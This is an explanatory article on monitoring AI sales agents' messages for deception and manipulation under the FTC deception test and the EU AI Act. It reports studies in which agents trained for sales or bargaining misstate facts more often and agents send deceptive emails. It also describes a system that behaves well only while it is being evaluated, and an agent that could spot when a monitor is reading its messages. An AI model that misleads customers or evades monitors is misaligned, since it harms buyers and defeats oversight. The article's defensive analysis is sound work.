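# Automated monitoring of AI agents' messages for deceptive and manipulative persuasion

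## What a monitor is asked to judge

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that can adapt to complex tasks, use tools and interact with its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Some agents write software, while others write messages to people, such as answers to shoppers' questions, offers in a price negotiation or appeals to voters. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun to put AI sales agents on their websites.

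A monitor is a second program that reads an agent's messages and passes, flags, rewrites or blocks them. Companies need one because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, human review is often impractical in a chat application with millions of users. Monitors routinely catch swear words and leaked card numbers. Detecting violations of consumer law is harder, because the law forbids misleading people as well as lying to them, and a message can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

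### What the monitor sees and does

A monitor always has the message, and it may also have the agent's earlier conversation with the customer. If it has the tool logs, it can see the agent's database queries and their results, and so check a claim such as "two left" against the actual stock. The operator's instructions show what the agent is supposed to achieve. No monitor has a full view of why the model wrote what it wrote. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on checking language models while they run, treats this limit as permanent, since a model's full reasoning state is inaccessible and only its outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, are available.

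*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the extra inputs matter. It covers 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another while running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A checker reviewed the emails afterwards in three stages. An LLM judge (a large language model prompted to label another system's text) read each email. Ordinary code then compared the email's factual claims with the simulator's event log, and another LLM judge read a summary of the reasoning the sender had produced before writing. For 69 emails that the first two stages had passed using only the text and the log, the reasoning showed that the sender knew it was misrepresenting something.

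Bengio and colleagues say a monitor can log, filter or modify content, flag odd activity and shut the system down. A monitor that checks messages before they reach the customer can stop a bad one, but it has to be quick, and each false alarm may block an honest sale. One that reads the archive overnight can work more slowly, but by then the customer has read the message and perhaps paid.

Making a monitor fast is easier than making it pick out the right messages, even when it is clear what counts as wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that makes no language-model calls and needs a median of 7 microseconds per task, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model. It looks for errors in the agent's use of tools and withholds the answer when it finds them. In a live comparison, the answers it withheld were no more likely to be wrong than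 answers picked at random.

### Why a sales agent may drift toward deception

Training can make an agent dishonest even if nobody wants that, because rewarding a model makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If the reward is for making a sale, and exaggerated pitches sell slightly better, training will favour exaggeration, because a sale earns the same reward whether or not the buyer understood the offer.

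In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested language models in three simulated settings. In the sales setting, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch from an Amazon product description. In the election setting, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and in the social media setting, it wrote a post from a news article. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.

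El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, throws the other away and trains the model to make the winner more probable: for a source text *a* and a winning message *m*, it minimises −log π(*m* | *a*), where π is the probability the model assigns. Text feedback adds a similar term for each character's written thoughts, so that the model also learns to predict why a message won. They measured success as the excess win rate, meaning the percentage points above 50 that the trained model scored against its untrained self. For harm, they had GPT-4o answer a fixed yes-or-no question about every message. The text-feedback results were these:

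| Setting | Model | Excess win rate (points) | Harm counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
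| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14.0% rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, came from training Llama with text feedback, which raised its win rate by 5.93 points.

Even the matched figure is weak evidence, because the whole rise comes from one of El and Zou's three runs of the misrepresentation check. In the other two, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The evidence is stronger with a second simulated audience, built from demographic profiles instead of characters, where Llama's rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and increased in every run. With the same audience, though, election disinformation no longer rose on average. Training a model to win can therefore make it misstate facts,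 but how often it does so depends heavily on the model, the task and the audience.

In one of their examples, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description does not mention silicone. A program can check the silicone claim against the description, but it is much harder to determine what a shopper takes "high-quality materials" to mean.

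People also found the trained model's pitches more persuasive. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the text-feedback version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They were not asked what they then believed about the product, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the better pitches won by misleading anyone.

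Bargaining produces a similar pattern. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle, rewarding it only for its own profit. Training the seller moved prices in its favour by 35 to 47% of the surplus, the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. An LLM judge also rated the trained seller up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4. It is less clear how much the dishonesty added to its profit. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the numerical offers, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage, while the trained seller kept its advantage but closed far fewer deals.

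On that scale, 0 stands for outright lies and 1 for "misleading but technically true". Five models without bargaining training averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, roughly the level of a misleading truth, when they knew something the other side did not.

Companies still have a reason to train models to sell. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a sales reward from −0.329 to +0.407, above the much larger GPT-5.4 (+0.309) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (+0.369). Models that haven't been trained to sell can also be dishonest. In the vending-machine simulation, the agents had instructions to run a profitable business but none that encouraged or forbade deception. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of their emails as misaligned, about 65% of those for false factual claims. The emails went to other agents, so the rate may well differ for messages to human customers.

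### Three legal tests

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive commercial practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC (2016) later restated the test in the same terms.

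A dark pattern is a design or wording that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Some rules against dark patterns are general. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Other rules list banned tricks, such as falsely stating that an offer will end very soon.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. According to INNOQ's online copy of *Article 5*, this means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies whether this is the system's objective or only its effect. Significant harm must also be likely, which according to the European Commission's *Recital 29* includes serious damage to health or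 financial interests.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

The tests use the same terms, but researchers have not agreed on what those terms mean. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. It includes what Bengio and colleagues call rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. Deception influences people by giving them a false belief. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, and it need not involve a falsehood. For example, a message can make a customer feel guilty about leaving without saying anything untrue.

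Bengio and colleagues call the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious, and say researchers disagree about how to identify the harmful kind. This difficulty affects measurement. Li and colleagues repeated their classification with judges from two other model families. Most of the disagreements about flagged emails (339 of 472) arose because one judge did not identify a checkable claim. The disagreements about interpretation were concentrated in the manipulation category, the only one of their flagged categories without an outside standard.

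Their definition of manipulation also includes framing that is misleading but not demonstrably false. The same framing could count as deception under the FTC's test, which is whether a reasonable consumer is likely to be misled. So a monitor told to flag manipulation and a monitor told to flag deception may disagree about a message that both have read correctly. An operator has to specify which test the monitor is applying before anyone can judge whether its answer is right.

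### One message, two readers

Suppose a booking site runs an agent and rewards it for each sale. The agent writes to a customer: "Only two rooms left at this price. Most guests add our free cancellation cover."

Two rooms do remain at 120 euros, but another 38 identical rooms are on sale at 121. Most guests do add the cover. A monitor with the booking records can confirm the room count and the claim about other guests. The word "free" is accurate for the first 14 days, after which the cover costs 9 euros a month.

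The message's first sentence is true, but it can inform one reader and mislead another. A travel agent who books this hotel every week knows that sites release rooms in price bands, so when she reads "only two rooms left at this price", she assumes there are more rooms for slightly more money and keeps comparing. A father booking a family trip on his phone late at night overlooks "at this price", concludes that the hotel is nearly full and pays at once. When they read the second sentence, she looks for the price after the trial period, while he assumes that "free" means he won't be charged and learns otherwise from his bank statement.

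The monitor can't determine from the booking records which of these readers is typical, so it needs an audience model, meaning any estimate of what the recipients of a message will come to believe and do because of it. The estimate can be a crude rule, such as that people take "only two left" as a sign of general scarcity, or it can rest on a survey of real guests. It can also come from a language model playing the guest. El and Zou used such a model to train their agents, so sellers may have an audience model before the monitor does. However, El and Zou used theirs to predict which message wins, not who ends up misinformed.

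The "do" in that definition matters as much as the "believe". The father might have booked the same room that night even if he had known about the other 38, in which case his mistake about the rooms didn't change what he did. Or he might have waited a day and found a cheaper hotel. A monitor can look up the room count in a database, but it can only estimate what he would have done if the message had been different. The FTC's deception test, the dark-pattern rules and the AI Act's ban all combine questions that a monitor can settle from the message and the records with questions that need a model of the audience.

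## The FTC deception test, step by step

The FTC set out its deception test in October 1983, over the dissent of two commissioners, in a letter to the chairman of a US House committee. Section 5 of the FTC Act declares deceptive practices unlawful but does not define them, so the FTC based its definition on decades of its own decisions and those of the courts.

The FTC's deception test has three elements, but a monitor would split one of them into finding what a message claims and working out what the claim means, which makes four steps. The FTC identifies a representation, omission or practice, determines its meaning, and asks whether it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and whether it is material. The steps differ in how much knowledge of the audience they require, from almost none to a great deal.

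### Finding the representation

A representation is anything a seller asserts, directly or by implication. An omission is deceptive when leaving out a fact makes the rest of the offer misleading. Practices include bait and switch, where a seller advertises a product it does not intend to sell.

The FTC considers the entire transaction or course of dealing, which for a chat agent means the whole conversation. A monitor that reads one message at a time may miss a false impression built up over several messages. The FTC does not have to find that anyone was actually misled, only that the practice is likely to mislead, so the test suits a monitor that checks messages before they are sent.

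Omissions are hard to judge at this step because every message leaves out nearly everything. A seller doesn't have to disclose a fact merely because buyers would benefit from knowing it. In 1976 the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska. The FTC's lawyers had alleged that buyers took the goods for local Native handiwork, but they had not shown that buyers believed this, and the commissioners would not infer it from looking at the objects. A year earlier, the commissioners had been more willing to presume a belief. They reasoned that some people who pay close to list price for a late-model used car will assume that nobody has used it in a way that lowers its value, so a dealer who doesn't disclose such use may mislead them.

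The hotel message makes three assertions: two rooms are left at this price, most guests add the cover, and the cover is free. A program can extract these, compare them with the booking records, and list what the message leaves out, including the 38 rooms at 121 euros and the monthly charge of 9 euros. The list could also include omissions that don't mislead, such as the age of the carpets. To pick out the ones that do, the monitor needs an estimate of what the message has led the customer to expect.

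### Fixing its meaning

The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, so the monitor can check "two rooms left at this price" directly against the booking records. Those records also show whether the seller had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it.

The FTC can often determine what a message implies by examining the message itself, including the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim and the transaction. For instance, the label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The Commission concluded that Listerine's maker had told buyers the mouthwash could cure or prevent colds by killing germs. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, it found that the advertisements conveyed proven superiority even though they generally did not use the word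 "established".

If the message alone does not show that reasonable consumers would infer the implied claim, the Commission requires outside evidence that they do. It accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys, copy tests (which show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it) and any other reliable evidence of how consumers interpret the message. Even in the Listerine and Anacin cases, the commissioners had more than the wording to consider.

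*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) cites a 1992 appeals-court decision about the food company Kraft for the rule that the Commission may rely on its own reading of an advertisement only if the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement. Otherwise, the Commission needs evidence from consumers.

It is hard to say which side of that line the hotel message falls on. "Only" suggests that rooms are running out, while "at this price" limits the claim to one rate. Commissioners could reasonably disagree about whether the message implies that the hotel is nearly full. It would help to run a copy test, in which travellers read the message and then estimate how many rooms the hotel still has.

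An LLM judge could list what the message implies much as a commissioner does, by estimating from the wording alone how the audience would understand it. The law gives commissioners the authority to make that estimate, within limits set by the courts, but a company using an LLM judge has to show that the judge's readings match those of real customers.

The Commission also judges a message by its net impression, meaning what it conveys as a whole. The FTC quotes a court's phrase for this, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A monitor that checks each sentence separately would pass the claims about the two rooms and about most guests, because both are true. But the sentences together may leave a customer thinking that the hotel is filling up, that other people are sensibly protecting themselves and that doing the same costs nothing.

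The line between express and implied claims is not always sharp. The agent said "the cover is free" without giving a time limit. One lawyer might call that an express claim that stops being true on day 15, and another might call it a true claim that implies the cover will stay free. A monitor that checks express claims against a database and implied claims with an audience model would handle the word differently depending on which lawyer wrote its instructions, so it would do better to run both checks.

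### Whose reading counts

In the US, the benchmark recipient is the reasonable consumer, an ordinary member of the audience who acts reasonably in the circumstances. This benchmark protects sellers from liability for eccentric misreadings. In a 1963 decision, the Commission said that a bakery may use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

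A reading can be reasonable even if it is not the most common one. If a message conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, though how large that minority must be is a question for survey evidence.

The monitor therefore does not need to decide whether the travel agent or the father is typical. Her correct reading does not protect the booking site if his is also reasonable and enough other guests share it. He overlooked three words, but the FTC accepts that reasonable consumers do not read everything.

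Evidence of the seller's intent can sometimes replace evidence of how readers interpret a message, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. If the operator instructs the agent to make guests feel that the hotel is almost full, a monitor with access to those instructions has good grounds for treating that interpretation as reasonable without surveying guests. The agent's reasoning might also be evidence of intent. Li and colleagues found that it revealed knowing misrepresentations in emails that had passed the earlier checks. But the FTC wrote its presumption for human advertisers, and it is unclear whether a model's reasoning counts as the intent of the company that runs it.

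When a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how the practice affects a reasonable member of that group. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, so a sentence that would not mislead a healthy reader may be deceptive when a company sends it to them. The test can also expect more of the reader. For example, the FTC would judge a drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know. Other groups can count too, depending on the facts of the case.

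The scarcity reading of the hotel message, then, would probably count on an ordinary booking site but might not on a trade website for travel agents. Advertisers choose a campaign's audience in advance, but an agent can adapt its wording to one customer, and it may know that she is 79 because she asked about a discount for pensioners. The 1983 statement does not settle whether that makes her part of a targeted group. A cautious monitor would change its benchmark whenever the conversation shows that the agent has fitted its pitch to a customer's age or illness.

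### Disclaimers and puffery

The booking site might argue that its terms and conditions mention the monthly charge. The FTC gives this kind of defense limited weight. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. Fine print may also fail to correct a misleading claim. In a 1962 case about the supermarket chain Giant Food, the hearing examiner found that very few readers, if any, would bother to read the disclaimer.

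Fine print is sometimes adequate, however. In a 1981 case, Litton Industries had advertised the results of surveys of service agencies. The Commission found one small-print note inadequate to correct the headline's description of who had taken part, but accepted another in the same campaign because its qualification was of limited relevance. In 1973 the Commission accepted that the body of a contest advertisement corrected its possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text.

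A monitor can measure the size and position of a disclosure and check whether customers have to pass through it to buy, as the contest entrants did. A checkout page that states "9 euros a month after 14 days" right beside the payment button discloses the price much better than a line in the terms and conditions, but this may not be a complete defence. The FTC warns that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A refund guarantee would not remove the deception either, although the Commission may consider one when deciding whether to prosecute.

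The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also tends to leave alone claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, and correctly stated opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. The hotel message contains no puffery, though "the cosiest rooms in the city" would probably qualify.

A word list cannot identify puffery reliably, because whether a phrase is puffery depends on how people understand it. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The Commission disagreed because, alongside the company's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make consumers more likely to believe the suggestion that this antenna was superior. The same difficulty arises with "high-quality materials", a phrase that El and Zou's trained model added to its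 pitch for a watch case. Shoppers may dismiss the phrase as sales talk or take it as a statement about what the case is made of.

### Deciding whether it matters

A false impression is deceptive only if it is also material. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same concept. Consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. In the father's case, the false impression is material if he would not have booked the same room that night had he known about the other 38.

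The Commission often avoids such questions by presuming materiality from the kind of claim or from what the seller knew and intended. Under each presumption, a monitor can check something easier to observe than a customer's decision.

| Ground for presuming materiality | What a monitor can check | The hotel message |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is express | Whether the words themselves make the claim | All three assertions |
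| The seller intended the implied claim | The operator's instructions | Scarcity, if the instructions call for urgency |
| The seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false | The records available to the seller | "Free", if it is read as having no time limit |
| The seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the omitted fact | Company documents such as complaints and refund requests | The monthly charge, if guests have complained about it |
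| The claim significantly involves health or safety | The subject of the claim | Does not apply |
| The claim concerns cost | The subject of the claim | The monthly charge |
| The claim concerns another central characteristic, such as purpose or efficacy | The subject of the claim and the type of product | Possibly the number of rooms left |

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, using an argument from the Supreme Court: a business that chooses to promote something presumably believes that consumers care about it, so its choice of claims is evidence of what matters to them. The argument fits an agent trained on sales fairly well, because training favoured sentences that helped to sell. It fits a model without that training less well, since the model may mention a feature only because hotel descriptions usually do.

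This presumption saves the monitor little work on the hotel message. The room count and the claim about other guests are true, so it doesn't matter whether they are material. The problem is what the message implies. If customers take "free" to mean that they will never pay, they are mistaken about cost, and the Commission can presume that the mistake is material. Material information can also affect conduct other than buying. A guest who knew about the charge might still accept the cover and set a reminder to cancel it on day 13.

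Materiality is harder to show for the scarcity claim. The claim perhaps concerns cost, since a customer who believes that the hotel is nearly full expects to pay more by waiting. The Commission can also infer materiality if the operator asked for urgency. If neither argument applies, the FTC promises "special caution", because its presumption that express claims are material does not extend to every implied claim. It may then require evidence that consumers would consider the information important: a reliable survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for a product with the advertised feature than for a comparable one without it. In the Anacin case, a large price gap between Anacin and plain aspirin would have helped to show that buyers cared about a supposedly special ingredient.

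A seller can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The booking site might show, for example, that guests who knew about the other 38 rooms booked just as quickly. A monitor that relies on presumptions can justify a flag without predicting anyone's behaviour, but the seller can challenge the flag. On the facts given, the sentence about the cover is the stronger case for deception. It is unclear whether the sentence about the rooms is deceptive until somebody asks travellers what they understood.

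The FTC may also decide not to bring a case. It looks closely before issuing a complaint about products that are inexpensive, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because sellers who depend on repeat customers have little reason to mislead them. A family's hotel booking does not really fit that description.

The test is limited to commerce, because Section 5 covers commerce and the 1983 statement ties materiality to decisions about a product or service. It doesn't cover an agent that misleads voters about a candidate's record, however many people the agent deceives. The disinformation that El and Zou counted in simulated campaign statements would therefore not be deceptive advertising under this test. A monitor for political messages could use the steps on meaning and reasonable readings, but the presumptions about cost and product characteristics would not apply. The monitor would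 have to estimate directly whether a false belief was likely to change a vote.

### What consumers expect of a chatbot

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the deception test to the design of AI systems. The FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. President Trump had ordered a statement on the subject in December 2025, and the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to request comments. At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the notice as a proposal.

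According to Sayyed's account of the proposal, AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems will try to give the best answer their technology and resources allow. The FTC's evidence includes advertising slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC infers that users expect answers free of undisclosed objectives, so a company that steers its system toward such an objective may deceive them. This reasoning does not cover honest errors caused by the limits of the technology.

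In the summary of its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC adds that steering may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. A company may be able to avoid the problem by clearly disclosing that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect.

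Sayyed agrees that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue objectives materially different from the ones they reasonably expect, but objects that the FTC has not followed its own 1983 procedure. Much of the quoted marketing looks like puffery, and the FTC has combined slogans from different companies into one implied promise by the whole industry. Sayyed argues that if the FTC believes consumers hear such a promise, it should produce surveys, copy tests or testimony for each company and each representation.

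The FTC does cite one figure on users' behavior, that they accept AI outputs without checking the facts more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe chatbots are trained to do. Someone who never checks an answer may still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes in its proposal that AI systems are likely to pursue several objectives at once, and that consumers will often expect this. It also exempts some safety-related limits, such as those for cybersecurity, without showing that users expect them more than they expect measures against discrimination.

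Other critics attack the FTC's evidence or its idea of accuracy. Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, objects that the FTC identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), commenting with two other organisations, points out that language models represent statistical patterns in language, which are not the same as the truth about the world. Sayyed notes that a request for marriage advice has many defensible answers, so there may be no single accurate output for a company to depart from.

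The critics are right that the evidence is thin, but the 1983 statement does not always require more evidence. In it, the FTC reserved the power to infer implied claims from the message itself and, in some omission cases, to presume what consumers believe. Whether it can do so here depends on how clearly the slogans convey a promise about the aims of training. "Like an expert in your pocket" might suggest competence to one user and impartiality to another. The Alaskan crafts case is an unhelpful precedent for the FTC because the commissioners declined to guess what buyers assumed.

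The booking site's agent raises a similar question on a smaller scale. A guest who asks it which room would suit a family may expect disinterested help, or may assume that a hotel's chatbot is there to sell, like a front-desk clerk. The proposal does not settle what the guest expects, because it concerns companies that market AI systems and its examples are ideological. Sayyed suggests that before finalising its policy, the FTC could use its power to demand information from companies, or conduct a formal rulemaking, to establish what AI companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens.

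## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, element by element

A seller breaks the FTC's rule by misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is harder to break, because it applies only when four conditions are all met: the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour; it appreciably impairs people's decision-making, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have; and significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

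The fullest official explanation of these phrases is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which it approved in February 2025. The guidelines have been available in all EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

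The Act prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The ban therefore applies to both the company that builds a sales agent and the company that runs it. It concerns what the system does over time more than any single message. One flagged message would be evidence, but a regulator would probably also want to know how often the agent writes such messages.

### The technique

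The original draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final Act covers all three types but doesn't define any of them.

Typical subliminal techniques are images shown too briefly to notice and sounds hidden beneath other sounds, which a chat agent that sends only text cannot produce. The European Commission also lists misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering users' sense of time to make them impatient. Written messages could do both, though calling them subliminal seems a stretch because the reader can see every word.

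Manipulative techniques are those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. People may notice the attempt and still be unable to resist it. The European Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and persuasive messages tailored to an individual's personal data, where either leads to significant harm.

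Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. One example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Another is a system that detects when someone is evaluating it and stops its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. An agent that could detect when a monitor was reading its messages might do the same.

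To apply this condition, a monitor has to recognise the technique in the wording, which it can attempt without knowing anything about the reader. Finding false information requires the company's records, and finding misleading information also requires some estimate of what readers will believe.

The ban appears to cover output that is accurate but misleading, although some critics say it does not. Article 5(1)(a) refers to deceptive techniques and does not mention falsehood. The European Commission includes both false and misleading information, and it cites a Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That ruling was about consumer law, which the Commission uses as a source of inspiration for the AI Act, so the Court could still interpret the Act differently.

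The criticism is stronger when applied to accidental errors. A generative system that incidentally presents false or misleading information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has explained its limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is not intended for or deployed in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

### Whether "purposefully" requires a human purpose

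A second criticism concerns the word "purposefully". A language model generates text by computing which words are likely to come next. If such a system can't have purposes, the ban seems to apply only when a human meant to manipulate. A booking site that merely rewarded its agent for sales could then say nobody intended the agent to frighten guests into booking.

The European Commission rejects this reading and says the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contains many examples of them or because human raters reward them during training. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. El and Zou's experiments, in which some models misstated facts more often after being trained to win customers, show how this could happen to a sales agent.

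The Act's wording gives some support to the European Commission's position. The ban applies if a technique has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective, and this alternative would cover fewer cases if every case needed a human manipulator. The argument isn't decisive, because a company could deliberately choose a manipulative technique without aiming at the kind of distortion the Act describes. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques, which the European Commission lists separately and without the adverb.

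Under the European Commission's reading, a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" is not using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. This creates a new difficulty, because the Commission does not explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour in a model that produces both in the same way.

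A monitor could help distinguish accidental from learned use of a technique by comparing how often it appears in an agent's messages before and after sales training. If false urgency appears in one message in ten thousand both before and after, it looks like an accident. If the rate rises with training, the agent has learned to use false urgency, whatever its operator intended. This comparison requires an archive of messages and access to the earlier model, but not an audience model.

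So the second criticism fails against the guidelines, but the word itself remains open to argument until the Court of Justice interprets it.

### Objective or effect

The objective can belong to the provider, to the company using the system, or to the system itself. The European Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in instructions and sales material. A company is unlikely to advertise a chatbot as manipulative, but if it has designed the chatbot to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements, the design shows the objective.

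A monitor can look for an objective in the operator's instructions and in the agent's reward. An instruction to make guests worry that the hotel is filling up would be strong evidence. A reward per sale is weaker evidence, because the agent earns it for honest sales too. A bonus for every guest still paying for the cover after the free period would be stronger evidence than a reward per sale, since the agent would profit from guests who forget to cancel. It would not be conclusive, because the agent would also profit from guests who like the cover.

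The alternative, an effect, has to be judged against what people would have done without the technique. For the European Commission, it is enough that the effect is likely or that the technique is capable of producing it, even if it has not yet occurred. This is judged from the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any information about how the system influences people in real life. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep users healthy but pushes some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer, say, a heart attack, the ban applies even if the provider did not intend this.

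The text of the Act arguably sets a stricter standard than the European Commission applies. Harm need only be "reasonably likely", but the Act does not attach that qualifier to "causing" people to take a different decision. The Commission treats a likely effect on the decision as enough, by analogy with consumer law on purchases. If the Court of Justice applied the literal wording, regulators might have to prove what customers actually decided and why. A monitor that checks messages before they are sent could not supply that proof, although it could still estimate the risk.

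### An impaired decision, and whose decision it is

Appreciable impairment means a substantially reduced ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and possibly the AI system's own effect on the person's behaviour. A monitor can check which options and risks the agent has mentioned, but it can't determine from the conversation alone whether the customer already knew about the others or read the agent's messages.

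Impaired judgement and a changed decision are separate conditions, and the first must lead to the second. The father, for instance, may have been misinformed without deciding any differently. Another guest may change her mind because the agent gave her accurate and useful information.

When a system affects a group, the European Commission asks how the technique would affect an average individual in the group it targets. The Commission takes this standard from EU consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If assessing the effect on an average individual is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may consider a specific individual instead.

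This exception matters for AI agents because they can write a new message for every customer. An audience model that predicts the average guest's reaction may then be the wrong tool. The monitor would need to estimate how one particular guest would react, based on what the conversation reveals about her, and it would usually have less evidence for that than for an estimate about thousands of guests.

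### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert, often exploiting psychological weaknesses and benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense. Persuasion is done openly. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Neither advertising nor using AI to personalise it is manipulative in itself.

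Consent can affect whether the ban applies. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is transparent about them and users freely agree. A practice is also more likely to count as persuasion rather than manipulation if it complies with consumer and data-protection law, so a monitor's findings under those laws would be relevant to the ban.

The European Commission's distinction between persuasion and manipulation is least helpful for ordinary selling. In persuasion, the Commission says, the AI system explains its objectives and the interests of both parties are aligned. Many human salespeople would not meet that description. Nor does a booking agent that does not disclose its reward per sale, but its silence does not by itself amount to manipulation. Much commercial communication falls between the two, and the Commission's guidelines leave it to case-by-case assessment.

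Some manipulation also can't be detected from the message alone. In another of the European Commission's examples, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The wording of the offer might be identical to that of an honest one. To detect the manipulation, a monitor would need the agent's tool logs, which could show that the agent had checked the customer's mood before choosing when to write.

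### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission considers its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and the cumulative effect of several actions. Injuries and serious damage to health are significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort generally are not. A chatbot that sells fraudulent products can cause significant financial harm, and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent can cause psychological harm that builds up slowly.

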